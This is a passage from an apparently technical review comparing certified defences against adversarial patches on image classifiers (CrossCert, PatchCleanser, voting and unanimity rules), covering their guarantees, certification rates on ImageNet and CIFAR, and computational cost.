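| Certified for recovery by | What a patch can change | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither label | Correct label, no alert |
| The first only | The second label | Correct label, perhaps with an alert |
| The second only | The first label, which is the output | Alert if the output is wrong |
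| Neither | Both labels | Alert if the output is wrong, provided no patch can give both the same wrong label |

The first row is the unwavering certificate, which the unanimity rule cannot provide. For the last row, CrossCert has to check how a patch in the same place could affect both defences. Using two different kinds of defence should help, because a patch that fools one may not fool the other in the same way.

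Zhou and colleagues also modified PatchCleanser to raise a warning when neither round of masking produces a set of copies that all agree. This does not weaken the unwavering certificate, because on any image that PatchCleanser certifies, the copies whose first mask hides the patch always agree, whatever the second mask hides.

With a vision transformer, CrossCert gave unwavering certificates to up to 44.7% of ImageNet images, 52.5% of CIFAR-100 images and 78.8% of CIFAR-10 images. An image needs a recovery certificate from both defences, so the weaker one, probably the voting defence, sets the limit. PatchCleanser alone certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images for recovery from 2% patches, while Li and colleagues reached at most 45.4% by voting, even with a large network. A defender who only wants correct labels would therefore do better with PatchCleanser alone, but would get no warning about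 the remaining images.

CrossCert certifies detection for 64.8% of ImageNet images against 2% patches, almost 10 points fewer than ViP. Most of this gap seems to come from the network, because the unanimity rule certified 64.9% in the HiCert experiments with a plain vision transformer that had the same clean accuracy as CrossCert (81.7%). Cross-checking therefore seems to reduce certified detection very little on ImageNet. It may reduce it by a few points on CIFAR-100, where CrossCert certifies 73.2% and the unanimity rule certifies about 78% with a similar transformer and slightly smaller patches.

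The larger drawback is computation. Zhou and colleagues describe CrossCert as much slower than other detectors because it runs two recovery defences. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser needs up to 666 masked copies of an image, while the unanimity rule needs 36. A vote over strips that move across a 224-pixel-wide image one pixel at a time would add 224 more.
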